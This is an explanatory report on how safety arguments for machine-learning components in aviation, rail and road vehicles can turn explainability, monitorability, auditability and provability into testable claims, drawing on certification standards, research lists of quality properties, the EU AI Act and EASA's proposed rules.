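# Explainability, monitorability, auditability and provability as claims in machine-learning safety arguments

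## Safety arguments and what machine learning changed

A safety argument is a structured case, made of claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers also call it a safety case, or an assurance case when it covers more than safety. In rail and defence, and for some medical devices, regulators or buyers expect one before a system goes into service.

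When part of a system has learned its behaviour from data, the safety argument often includes a claim that this part is explainable (the people who need to understand its behaviour can do so), monitorable (it produces enough information in operation for someone to detect trouble in time), auditable (an outsider can examine how its makers developed and checked it) or provable (mathematics can establish that it meets stated requirements). To judge these claims, a reader needs to know what conventional software has that learned software mostly lacks, because the claims are meant to make up for it.

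### Claims, reasoning and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in its online acquisition safety guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. The environment matters because a vehicle that is safe on roads may not be safe on rough ground. At a minimum, the guidance requires evidence that the system meets its safety requirements (or that something else makes up for a shortfall), that these were the right requirements, and that each derived requirement can be traced to and from its source.

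A claim is a statement in the argument that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is what the support finally comes down to: a test report, an analysis, a record of past service. A reasoning step connects them. A small invented example:

- **Claim:** the doors of the train cannot open while it is moving.
- **Reasoning step:** they could open only if the speed sensor wrongly read zero or the lock failed, so it is enough to rule out both.
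- **Evidence:** test reports for the sensor and a failure analysis of the lock.

An assessor, the independent person or body that judges the argument, might object that the test reports cover an older model of sensor. A more serious objection would be that the argument overlooks the doors' emergency handle. The claim could then be false even if the evidence were flawless, because the fault would be in the reasoning.

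Most people who draw such arguments use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims are called "goals" and are drawn as rectangles. Reasoning steps are "strategies", drawn as parallelograms, and references to evidence are "solutions", drawn as circles. A solid arrowhead means "supported by", and a hollow one attaches context, an assumption or a justification. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself. A strategy also cannot lead directly to evidence, so the train example would need two further goals, one for the sensor and one for the lock, each with its own solution. The author could then put "there is no other way for the doors to open" in an oval marked A, for assumption, where the assessor will see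 it.

All this makes an argument easier to challenge, which is the reason for drawing it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument does not make it any truer.

### How engineers assure conventional software

For ordinary software, the evidence comes from a process that engineers have refined over decades. The NASA researcher Goodloe describes the version used in civil aviation in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers write down what the system must do, analyse what could go wrong, and turn both into a specification. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when it is precise enough to check a system against. Formally, ψ describes the conditions at the start and φ the conditions required at the end. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S stops in a state where φ holds. Any other outcome is undesired behaviour,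 so programmers and testers can both work from the same statement.

Next, the engineers establish traceability by refining each requirement into smaller ones until they reach program code, and recording the link at every step. They can then find requirements that no code implements, and code that traces to no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. For the most critical programs, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires the tests to drive every decision in the code, and every condition inside a decision, to each of its possible outcomes. If the tests never run a branch, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

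The worse a failure would be, the more of this a team must do. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (Mobility Engineering, 2017) describes aviation's five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Rail and road vehicles also have graded levels. In rail, an independent assessor also examines the safety case before approval. No authority certifies the individual equipment in cars, and manufacturers adopt the main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, voluntarily.

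The grading is also partly numerical. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US guidance for large aeroplanes, relates the probability of a failure to its severity. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French engineers and researchers, gives the limit for a function as critical as flight control as one loss in a billion flight hours, with no single failure allowed to cause it. Nobody tests software against that figure directly. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes that people made in specifying, designing or coding it. Regulators instead rely on stricter rules to make such mistakes rarer, and treat those that remain under the strictest rules as an acceptable risk.

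### When behaviour comes from data

Programmers work deductively, writing the rules that govern a program's behaviour. Machine learning produces those rules inductively, from examples. A specification that once applied only to the code must therefore also cover the data and the learning process, as Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) note in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, their review of 217 papers.

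Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. In the systems discussed here, the model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines its inputs according to adjustable weights and passes the result to the next layer. Developers keep some examples out of training and use them afterwards as test data, to measure how well the model performs on new inputs. An ML component is the part of a larger system that consists of the trained model and the data processing around it.

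The operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in standards) is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. It can be narrow. In June 2020, a United Nations body adopted the first rules for automated lane keeping, which limited the systems to 60 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

The conventional routine is hard to apply to a requirement such as "the car detects pedestrians". Delseny and colleagues note that the dictionary definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary then defines "person" in terms of "human", and following the definitions further never produces one that a program could apply to the pixels of an image. Goodloe similarly points out that a developer may have gigabytes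 of labelled bird pictures and still have no specification of a hummingbird. The examples then serve as the specification, so they need the properties of one, including completeness and correctness, which are very hard to show for a set of photographs.

Traceability fails along with the specification. The code of a neural network is a short series of arithmetic operations that runs in much the same way for every input, and a pedestrian detector differs from a bird classifier mostly in its weights. An engineer cannot trace "detect pedestrians" to a line of code or to a particular weight, because the behaviour depends on the combined effect of all the weights. Code coverage also loses its meaning, because almost any single image will exercise nearly all the code. Some researchers instead measure how many of a network's units the tests activate, but Goodloe considers that kind of coverage easy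 to reach and of little use to an assessor.

Engineers sometimes use learning to replace a function they already know how to specify, because the learned version runs faster or needs less memory. They can then check the new component against the old requirements. Goodloe gives aircraft fuel management as a possible case. The lack of a specification is most serious in perception, where learning is most useful because nobody could write the rules.

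### Errors by design

In principle, a conventional program that gives a wrong answer contains a mistake that someone can find and fix. A trained model gives some wrong answers even when everyone has done their job properly. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relation between input and output, the training data are only a sample, and the training procedure may stop short of the best parameters. ISO 26262 covers random errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software, meaning those with a definite cause that a design change can remove. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned software has both kinds of error and that existing software standards therefore do not fit it.

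The usual error rate does not translate directly into a safety figure either, because it measures wrong answers per input, whereas safety engineers count failures per hour. The white paper gives the example of a pedestrian detector that errs once in a thousand cases. In a city, with one obstacle to recognise per minute, it would produce 0.06 failures per hour (60 × 10⁻³). In the countryside, with one obstacle per hour, the same model would produce 0.001. An error rate also gives all errors equal weight unless its designers decide otherwise, even though missing a pedestrian can kill someone and braking for an obstacle that isn't there usually will not.

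Neither figure is close to one in a billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the billion-hour limit applies to aircraft, and a detector that misses someone in one camera image may well find them in the next. But the gap is too large to close by engineering the model more carefully. When a model's error rate far exceeds the acceptable risk, Delseny and colleagues want another part of the system, independent of the model, to catch its errors.

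### What a test result covers

Test data seem to offer a way out: if no one can specify the behaviour, one can at least measure it. The mathematics shows how far that goes. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs *X* and right answers *Y* that the component will meet in operation, and let *L* be 1 when the model *f* is wrong and 0 when it is right. The quantity that matters for safety is the true error rate,

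R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], the average over *P*.

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows *P*. What developers can compute is the average over *N* cases that they happen to have,

R̂(f) = (1/N) Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).

A model's error rate on a set of cases is a good estimate of its error rate in operation if it never met the cases in training, they are independent draws from *P*, and there are enough of them. The number needed depends on the method. Delseny and colleagues use a classical theorem that bounds the operational error from performance on the training data. For a large network, a margin of one in 100,000 would take around 10¹⁵ examples, which is impractical. Testing on held-back data takes far fewer. By a standard statistical rule, if a model makes no errors on about 300,000 independent cases, its true error rate is below one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

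Developers can sometimes solve the problem of volume by spending more money, but the condition about *P* is harder to meet. If they collected their images in dry weather and the car drives into snow, or a new kind of scooter appears on the streets, or a supplier changes the camera, the component draws its inputs from a different distribution. The old test result then no longer gives its error rate, however large the sample was. A written requirement backed by a proof or thorough tests covers every input it names, but a measured error rate covers only data like the test data, so someone has to argue separately that the operating domain will supply such data.

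### Certifying the process or the product

Tambon and colleagues use "certification" to mean an outside body's written confirmation that something meets the requirements set for it. Certification can be process-based or property-based. In process-based certification, the developer shows that the team carried out a prescribed series of steps, and the certifier accepts this as assurance that the product complies. Most current standards, including DO-178C, work this way. An example of a process claim is "the team met all 71 objectives." In property-based certification, the developer shows that the product itself has certain stated qualities, whatever steps led to it. An example of a property claim is "a small change in the input never changes the output."

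Machine learning weakens the process route as it stands. Several of the prescribed steps assume there is a specification to trace from. The route also relies on careful work leaving few mistakes, but many of a trained model's errors don't come from careless work. Standards bodies can add steps for data collection and training, but even a team that follows them perfectly will deliver a component that is sometimes wrong, and the certifier will still want to know how wrong it can be and under what conditions.

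The difficulty specific to the property route is showing that the chosen properties together cover everything that certification is for. The US Federal Aviation Administration began work on such a set in 2016 and by 2019 had settled on three properties: the intended behaviour is the right one, the implementation matches it, and anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. Few would dispute these, but Delseny and colleagues judge them too abstract to use without refinement. They also note that the two routes can be combined.

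Their white paper, dated March 2021, comes from the certification workgroup of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research programme. The workgroup met at a research institute in Toulouse and included mathematicians, computer scientists, and certification and safety specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway operator SNCF. It considered only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. The workgroup started from the question "What properties should a ML-based system possess to be certified?" Its members first hoped to trace each design choice, and each fault it might introduce, to its effect on the safety of the whole system. Training proved too opaque and complex for that, so they answered the question with intermediate qualities of the component, including explainability and auditability,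 which they called high-level properties and considered necessary but not sufficient for certification.

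## Defining each property so that it can be checked

A claim has to be true or false, so the high-level properties on the DEEL workgroup's list are not yet claims. Delseny and colleagues define several of them, including explainability and auditability, as "the extent to which" something can happen. "The model is explainable" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the extent. Other groups define the same words differently enough that an author and an assessor can agree on a sentence while meaning different things by it.

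### The eight DEEL properties

The workgroup settled its definitions by discussion, drawing on the research literature and existing standards. The right-hand column shows what each definition is about.

| Property | Definition | About |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The extent to which someone independent can examine the system's development and verification process | The process |
| Data quality | The extent to which data are free of defects and have the desired features | The data |
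| Explainability | The extent to which the model's behaviour can be made understandable to humans | The model |
| Maintainability | The ability to extend or improve a system while it still meets its unchanged requirements | The system |
| Resilience | The ability of a system to keep operating after an error or fault | The system |
| Robustness | Globally, the ability to perform the intended function on abnormal or unknown inputs; locally, the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent responses | The system |
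| Specifiability | The extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely | The system |
| Verifiability | The ability to evaluate an implementation and determine whether it meets its requirements | The implementation |

Only explainability is explicitly about the trained model. Auditability is about how people built and checked the system, so testing the finished component cannot show whether the system is auditable.

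The workgroup judged the eight properties, taken together, to be necessary but not sufficient. A team that has demonstrated all eight still has to argue that its system is safe. "Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than usual. The specialists reached this judgement by consensus, having originally looked for properties with "a positive impact" on the ability to certify a system. They also expected that which properties a team must demonstrate, and how deeply, would vary from system to system. An assessor can therefore fairly ask why an argument leaves out a property, but cannot reject the argument for that reason alone.

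The list includes verifiability instead of provability. The white paper introduces provability later, first in connection with Reluplex, a method for proving properties of some neural networks, and then as one of two ways to verify a component. The list also omits monitorability, although the workgroup's members relied on monitoring in several places. They wanted monitors to make up for training data that may not represent real operation, and to decide when a system should hand control back to a human. They treated monitoring as something the surrounding system does and did not define a property that the component must have for monitoring to work.

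The white paper lists eight properties and has chapters on all of them except auditability and maintainability.

### Confiance.ai and the international standard

Confiance.ai, a French research programme whose contributors include Thales, Renault and Valeo, produced longer lists. *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms for Engineering AI-Based Safety-Critical Systems*, by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, sorts about two dozen attributes by engineering discipline. It puts monitorability and auditability under software and system engineering, provability under safety and cybersecurity, and explainability, in a shared entry with interpretability, under human-AI interaction. This helps a project manager decide who should do the work, but the list doesn't define the attributes, so an assessor has nothing to check.

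The programme's later groupings are different again. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) divide the attributes into technology, interaction, ethics and relations with third parties such as auditors. They want to score the attributes and combine them into an overall rating. Explainability fits under both interaction and ethics, and they call their placement of such attributes an "arbitrary choice". In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues (2024) use six broad attributes. Monitorability is not one of them, but they include ease of monitoring in "operability", the ability to keep a system working safely and reliably.

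The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 extends the general software-quality standard, ISO/IEC 25010, to AI systems. Its first edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines qualities such as robustness, transparency and user controllability, but none of the four properties. Of the four, it mentions only explainability, in a note that lists it among the many things that "societal and ethical risk mitigation" includes.

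The standard defines "intervenability" as the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. A claim of monitorability usually needs a claim of intervenability beside it, because even good warning signs from a component do little for safety if nobody can act on them.

National standards bodies voted on a draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 between December 2025 and March 2026, and ISO lists it as still under development. The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, adds environmental sustainability and a set of qualities for AI services, including traceability. Its new and revised characteristics do not include explainability, monitorability, auditability or provability.

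### The Software Engineering Institute's quality model

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026), published by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives definitions meant for testing. It criticizes ISO/IEC 25059 for mixing qualities of a whole system with qualities of the ML component inside it. Its example is "co-existence", a product's ability to share an environment with other products without harming them. A team that has only the model cannot test co-existence. Such teams are common because companies often leave model development to a separate group or buy the model from outside.

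They therefore built a list of qualities that a developer can test on the component alone. They started with 163 attributes from five sources: ISO/IEC 25010, ISO/IEC 25059, a companion standard on quality in use, a paper from the travel company Booking.com and an academic study. They wrote each attribute on a card with its definition and merged duplicates until they had 80 groups. Four team members, two from software engineering and two from data science, then labelled every group:

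- The attribute applies to the component, so a developer can test it there.
- The attribute applies to the system but places requirements on the component.
- The attribute applies strictly to the system, so only a test of the whole system can settle it.

A group could have both of the first two labels, and 40 did. The four specialists agreed only moderately at first (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they resolved their disagreements by discussion. So even specialists who have the definitions often disagree about whether a property belongs to the component. The four kept the 44 groups that a developer can test on the component, wrote new definitions, and after more merging and sorting arrived at 30 attributes in seven categories.

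Monitorability, one of the 30, is the capability of a component to produce data that the system or an operator can use to measure how it is running and take action. Explainability is the capability to provide information that explains the component's outputs in human terms. Auditability, verifiability and provability are not on the list. Leaving out auditability, at least, fits the list's purpose, since an audit in DEEL's sense examines records and people, which a developer cannot test on the component. The closest listed property to verifiability is "testability", the capability of a component to support tests and make its failures visible.

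In August and September 2025 the team surveyed practitioners about the list and received 22 complete responses. The team first asked, in an open question, which properties the respondents usually test or should test. Of the 128 answers, about 19 per cent were accuracy and similar measures, followed by inference quality, latency and bias at about 6 per cent each. The respondents then rated all 30 attributes. Their ratings placed explainability among the five least important to test and the five hardest to test, and monitorability among the five easiest.

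Twenty-two people are too few to support a ranking. Each respondent accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so a single changed answer could move an attribute several places. Even in a random sample of this size, an opinion held by half the respondents could be held by anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent of practitioners. The team instead invited its respondents from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation. More than half had no knowledge of quality attributes or had only read about them. Lewis and colleagues list the small sample as a threat to their conclusions.

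The wording of the definitions matters as much as the sample. A developer can easily show that a component is monitorable in this sense by checking that it logs its response times and some signs of declining performance. But a safety argument depends on whether those logs would reveal trouble early enough for someone to prevent an accident, which the survey did not ask about. The low rating for explainability is limited in a similar way, because respondents were judging it as something to test on ML components in general. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis might rate it differently.

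### Words that are easy to confuse

*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) compares AI policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups, and concludes that developers need four families of technology to meet these policies: fairness, explainability, auditability, and safety and security. The main sources treat explainability, monitorability, auditability and provability as follows.

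| Source | Explainability | Monitorability | Auditability | Provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delseny and colleagues | Humans can come to understand the model's behaviour | Not on the list | An independent party can examine development and verification | Not on the list; defined under verifiability |
| Mattioli and colleagues | Named, together with interpretability | Named | Named | Named |
| Lewis and colleagues | The component provides information that explains its outputs | The component produces data that the system or operator can act on | Not included | Not included |
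| ISO/IEC | Named in a note | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Toreini and colleagues | Stakeholders get explanations of outcomes and actions | Treated as part of auditability | Third parties can supervise, challenge or monitor the model in operation | Not a separate category |

Explainability and interpretability cause the most confusion because some authors equate them. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency document, defines interpretability as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability". Lewis and colleagues separate the two: an interpretable component is transparent in its execution and shows how its inputs relate to its outputs, while an explainable one gives reasons for its decisions in human terms. By those definitions, a formula that adds up forty weighted blood measurements is interpretable because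 anyone can see what each measurement contributes, but it may not explain the result in terms the patient understands.

Delseny and colleagues treat "interpretability" as one of two properties of a good explanation, the other being completeness. An explanation is interpretable if a person can connect it with ideas they already have, and complete if it describes enough for the person's goal. The two properties conflict. A pilot needs an explanation simple enough to grasp in seconds, whereas a developer looking for a fault needs detail that the pilot would find useless. The white paper also defines "understanding" in a way that an assessor can test. A person understands a system if they can predict how it will behave without running it.

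The TAID Working Group suggests measuring interpretability with LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input influenced a model's output. But producing an explanation with LIME does not show that anybody understood the explanation or that it was correct.

Verifiability is broader than provability. In the white paper, a team can verify a requirement by mathematical proof, by testing, or possibly by other means such as inspection. Most verifiable requirements will never have a proof. Confiance.ai lists "provability" and "verifiability (test)" separately, which narrows verifiability to testing. A supplier who promises a "verifiable" component could have a proof or only test results, so an assessor should ask which.

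Only particular statements about a component can be proved, so Delseny and colleagues define provability by the set of properties that mathematics can guarantee. They add that a larger set means a higher degree of provability. Taken literally, that would rank a component with ten trivial guarantees above one with a single guarantee against collisions. An assessor should therefore check which properties the team can prove before counting them.

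Auditability and transparency differ in who chooses the information. ISO/IEC defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders. The maker can achieve that by publishing a description, whereas in an audit the outsider decides what to examine, including things the maker might have preferred to leave out. A company that opens its training records to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement can be auditable without being transparent to the public. A company can also publish a long, honest description of its model but keep no records that would let anyone check it. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) notes that auditability may require transparency, and regards it as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

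The sources in the table also disagree about what an auditor examines. Delseny and colleagues say it is how people developed and verified the system, while Toreini and colleagues say it is how the model operates. An assessor with the full development file may be unable to see what the model is doing in service, and a regulator who can send test questions to a running model may learn nothing about its training data. A claim of auditability therefore has to state which kind of access it covers.

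The last confusion is between properties of the component and properties of the system. Lewis and colleagues treat the monitor as part of the system but outside the ML component. A lane detector that reports its confidence for every camera image is therefore monitorable even if nothing in the car reads the reports, while the car's ability to respond in time is a property of the system.

Designers can connect the two levels by deriving the component's requirements from the system's. If the driver needs several seconds to take over, the detector must report a fading view of the lane early enough to allow that time. The distinction between levels also came up in the survey, where several respondents noted that "scalability" was missing from the list. The team replied that it had removed scalability because it is a quality of the system. For a component, scalability depends mainly on how fast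 the model responds and how easily engineers can deploy it, and the list covers both.

### From a word to a claim

Most of these differences disappear once the author of a safety argument answers five questions about the property.

1. **Of what?** The answer may be the trained model, the ML component, the whole system, the data or the development records, and it should include the version.
2. **For whom?** An explanation for a pilot will not satisfy a developer. Awadid and colleagues observe that a safety engineer and a data engineer may have different views even of "accuracy".
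3. **For which purpose?** The purpose fixes how much is enough. As Delseny and colleagues point out, nobody needs general relativity to predict where a ball will land.
4. **Under which conditions?** Awadid and colleagues hold that nobody can assess these properties unless the operating domain is clearly defined. They find that many prototypes leave it undescribed or define it vaguely as whatever the training data covered, which makes the claim circular.
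5. **What would show it false?** Awadid and colleagues want every basic attribute to come with something observable, either a measurement or an expected proof. The author should write down the result that would sink the claim before collecting any evidence, because it is tempting afterwards to settle for whatever the evidence happened to show.

Answering the first four questions turns a matter of degree into a definite claim. The fifth checks the result, because a claim is still too vague if its author can't describe any finding that would count against it. A definite claim can still be irrelevant, since an author can narrow the purpose and conditions until the claim is easy to support but no longer matters to anyone's safety. The assessor therefore has to judge the choice of claim as well as the evidence for it.

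Applied to invented examples, the questions produce claims like these:

- **Explainable:** With the image regions that version 3 of the model highlights, radiologists reading adult chest X-rays from the hospital's own scanners can tell when to overrule it, and the claim is false if they catch no more of its errors with the highlights than without them.
- **Monitorable:** Throughout the lane-keeping system's operating domain, the lane detector's confidence signal enables a separate monitor to warn the driver at least ten seconds before the car can no longer hold its lane, which is time enough to take over, and one such failure with a shorter warning would show the claim false.
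- **Auditable:** For as long as a train uses the signal-recognition model, an assessor who had no part in building it can establish from the maker's records how the maker tested the installed version against each safety requirement, in order to decide whether to accept it, and the claim is false if the assessor picks a requirement and cannot find its tests.
- **Provable:** For every distance, speed and heading within the specified ranges, a proof that the certification authority can recheck establishes that the collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft, so the authority need not rely on test cases for that requirement, and a single input that produced such advice, or an error in the proof, would show the claim false.

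## Finding out which properties the rules require

Rule-makers often mention explainability by name, but they mostly cover monitorability and auditability under other headings, such as human oversight, logging and technical documentation. They rarely require mathematical proof. An engineer therefore has to work out from a rule's wording which property it requires, and then how binding it is.

A law binds everyone within its scope, but a proposal is not binding, even if an authority already applies its content to individual applicants. Standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract makes them compulsory, but in practice a supplier may have little choice about following them. For example, DO-178C, the airborne software standard, is formally voluntary, but aviation authorities accept it as a way to show compliance, and a supplier who prefers another method has to persuade them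 that it is as good.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main technical requirements concern "high-risk" systems. AI inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Three articles of the Act are relevant to the properties discussed here.

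Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. A system can meet this test without anyone understanding how its model works internally. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) treats transparency and the interpretability of outputs as separate requirements. This distinction is useful to an assessor because a system with an excellent manual can still produce individual outputs that puzzle its users.

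Article 12 requires the system to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, let the maker track the system after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. They serve both auditability and monitorability, but an investigator can read them months after an accident, while someone monitoring the system needs a signal beforehand. A system that stores a complete log but sends no live warnings could satisfy much of Article 12 without supporting a claim that anyone will detect trouble in time.

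Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to such a claim. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The measures the maker must take depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

The Act requires makers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and makers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. It sets no numerical minimum for how well a user must understand an output or how early a warning must come. Even for accuracy, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and leaves the maker to declare the figure.

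None of these three articles applies to regulated products yet. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date, a year later than the original one. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act to make 2 December 2027 the latest starting date.

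Whether the articles apply directly to a product depends on its sector. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies them directly to medical devices. For aircraft, trains and road vehicles, it instead requires EU lawmakers to take them into account when writing rules for those sectors. A company that builds train-control systems therefore has to check whether a railway rule includes Article 12's requirement, because Article 12 does not itself apply to the company's product.

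### European aviation's proposed rules

Aviation has gone furthest in writing such rules. On 10 November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. The NPA covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. The NPA is not binding until EASA and the EU complete those steps.

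The proposal builds on EASA's "concept paper", a guidance document reissued several times since 2021. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare it with the US approach in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The second issue, which they quote, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". EASA distinguishes development explainability, for engineers and auditors who need to justify the model's behaviour or find a fault, from operational explainability, for pilots, controllers and other users.

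Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, an article in the aviation training press, describes similar requirements in the NPA. Explanations must be relevant, valid, suitably detailed and given at a suitable time. Some must come before a decision takes effect, so that someone such as an instructor can step in, while others can come afterwards.

The definition uses the word "appropriate" instead of a number, so the applicant has to argue that a given pilot, at a given moment, gets enough information soon enough. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, likewise holds that explanations should be "fit for the safety and operational context". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the guidance, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where full insight into the model's internal logic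 is out of reach.

For monitoring, EASA told the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to "define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and maintain traceable records". The indicators must be measurable, but each organisation chooses its own and decides what counts as a deviation. In its conference paper, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect degrading performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Reporting only a high score in pre-approval tests does not answer that question.

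The concept paper lists three purposes for recording: to monitor whether the system is operating safely, to support the applicant's continuing safety assessment, and to help investigate accidents and incidents. A team can use these purposes to decide what to record. For instance, a daily average of the model's confidence might show slow degradation, but an accident investigator could learn almost nothing from it about the last minute of a flight.

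Auditability also depends on records from development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects documentation that lets engineers and auditors trace each version of a model from the raw data through the training runs to the deployed model. EASA's conference paper also advises authorities to decide early what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review themselves. Whether a rule requires the maker to keep such records is a separate question from how an auditor examines them.

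Objective LM-04 in the concept paper requires applicants to provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning limits on how far the model's performance on new data may fall short of its measured performance. EASA does not set a single value for all applicants. Establishing these bounds from theory alone would require impractically many examples for a large network, so applicants typically combine theory with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. EASA is also exploring formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, as an acceptable but optional way to meet its objectives.

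### When guidance becomes a condition

EASA published Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024, and it remains the latest final version. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be in another place or absent altogether.

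The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which covers the opening chapters, quotes a statement that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". It also describes two new kinds of oversight for advanced automation. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system takes over the monitoring. Both make monitorability more important, because an explanation written for a pilot is of little use on a flight without one, but a person or system must still notice when the component has a problem.

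An applicant may still have to comply with parts of the concept paper. EASA already handles early projects through special conditions and certification review items, which set or discuss requirements for a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency bases these on the concept paper's objectives. A company that has accepted a special condition on explainability must meet it, whatever the status of the general guidance, so the engineer should read the project's own certification documents before the published ones.

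EASA will also initially refuse learned components in items at the two most critical of aviation's five development assurance levels, A and B, and it accepts only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service. Explainability evidence does not exempt an applicant from these limits. According to the blog post, the proposed third issue includes the idea that a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where failure would be catastrophic.

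### The joint industry standard

EASA's texts set objectives, and industry is writing a standard on how to meet them. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324, and its American partner, SAE International, calls it ARP6983.

The standard is still a draft. An older EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025 as the target for publication. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August 2025, gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The delays are unsurprising, since the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. If a supplier claims to follow ED-324 before it is published, the safety argument should identify which draft the supplier followed.

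Draft 7, the version in the slides, covers air-traffic systems and airborne systems up to level C. Like EASA's guidance, it covers only supervised models that do not change in service. It excludes human factors and information security, on which EUROCAE plans separate reports, so it will not settle whether a pilot can use an explanation.

The committee goes further than EASA in its use of numbers. It states in its slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers set requirements for performance and data quality at the level of the whole system, and the component either meets them or fails. An assessor can check this much more easily than a phrase such as "appropriate timing". But the approach relies heavily on whoever derived the thresholds, because a component can meet them all and still behave dangerously in a situation none of them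 covers. The draft does require a hazard assessment first and links the amount of evidence to the effect a failure would have.

### The US route and the black box

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent of the NPA. It works project by project, using "issue papers" in which the agency and an applicant agree how to show that a novel design complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, which employs a member of their team. Collins replaced a heavy computation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It deliberately chose a function at level D, where failure has only minor effects.

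The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention explanations of individual recommendations in their summary of the evidence. The case shows that an authority can agree on evidence for a learned component without making explanations central, but this component gives advice that a pilot is free to ignore. For more demanding uses, the final report of a US research project, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

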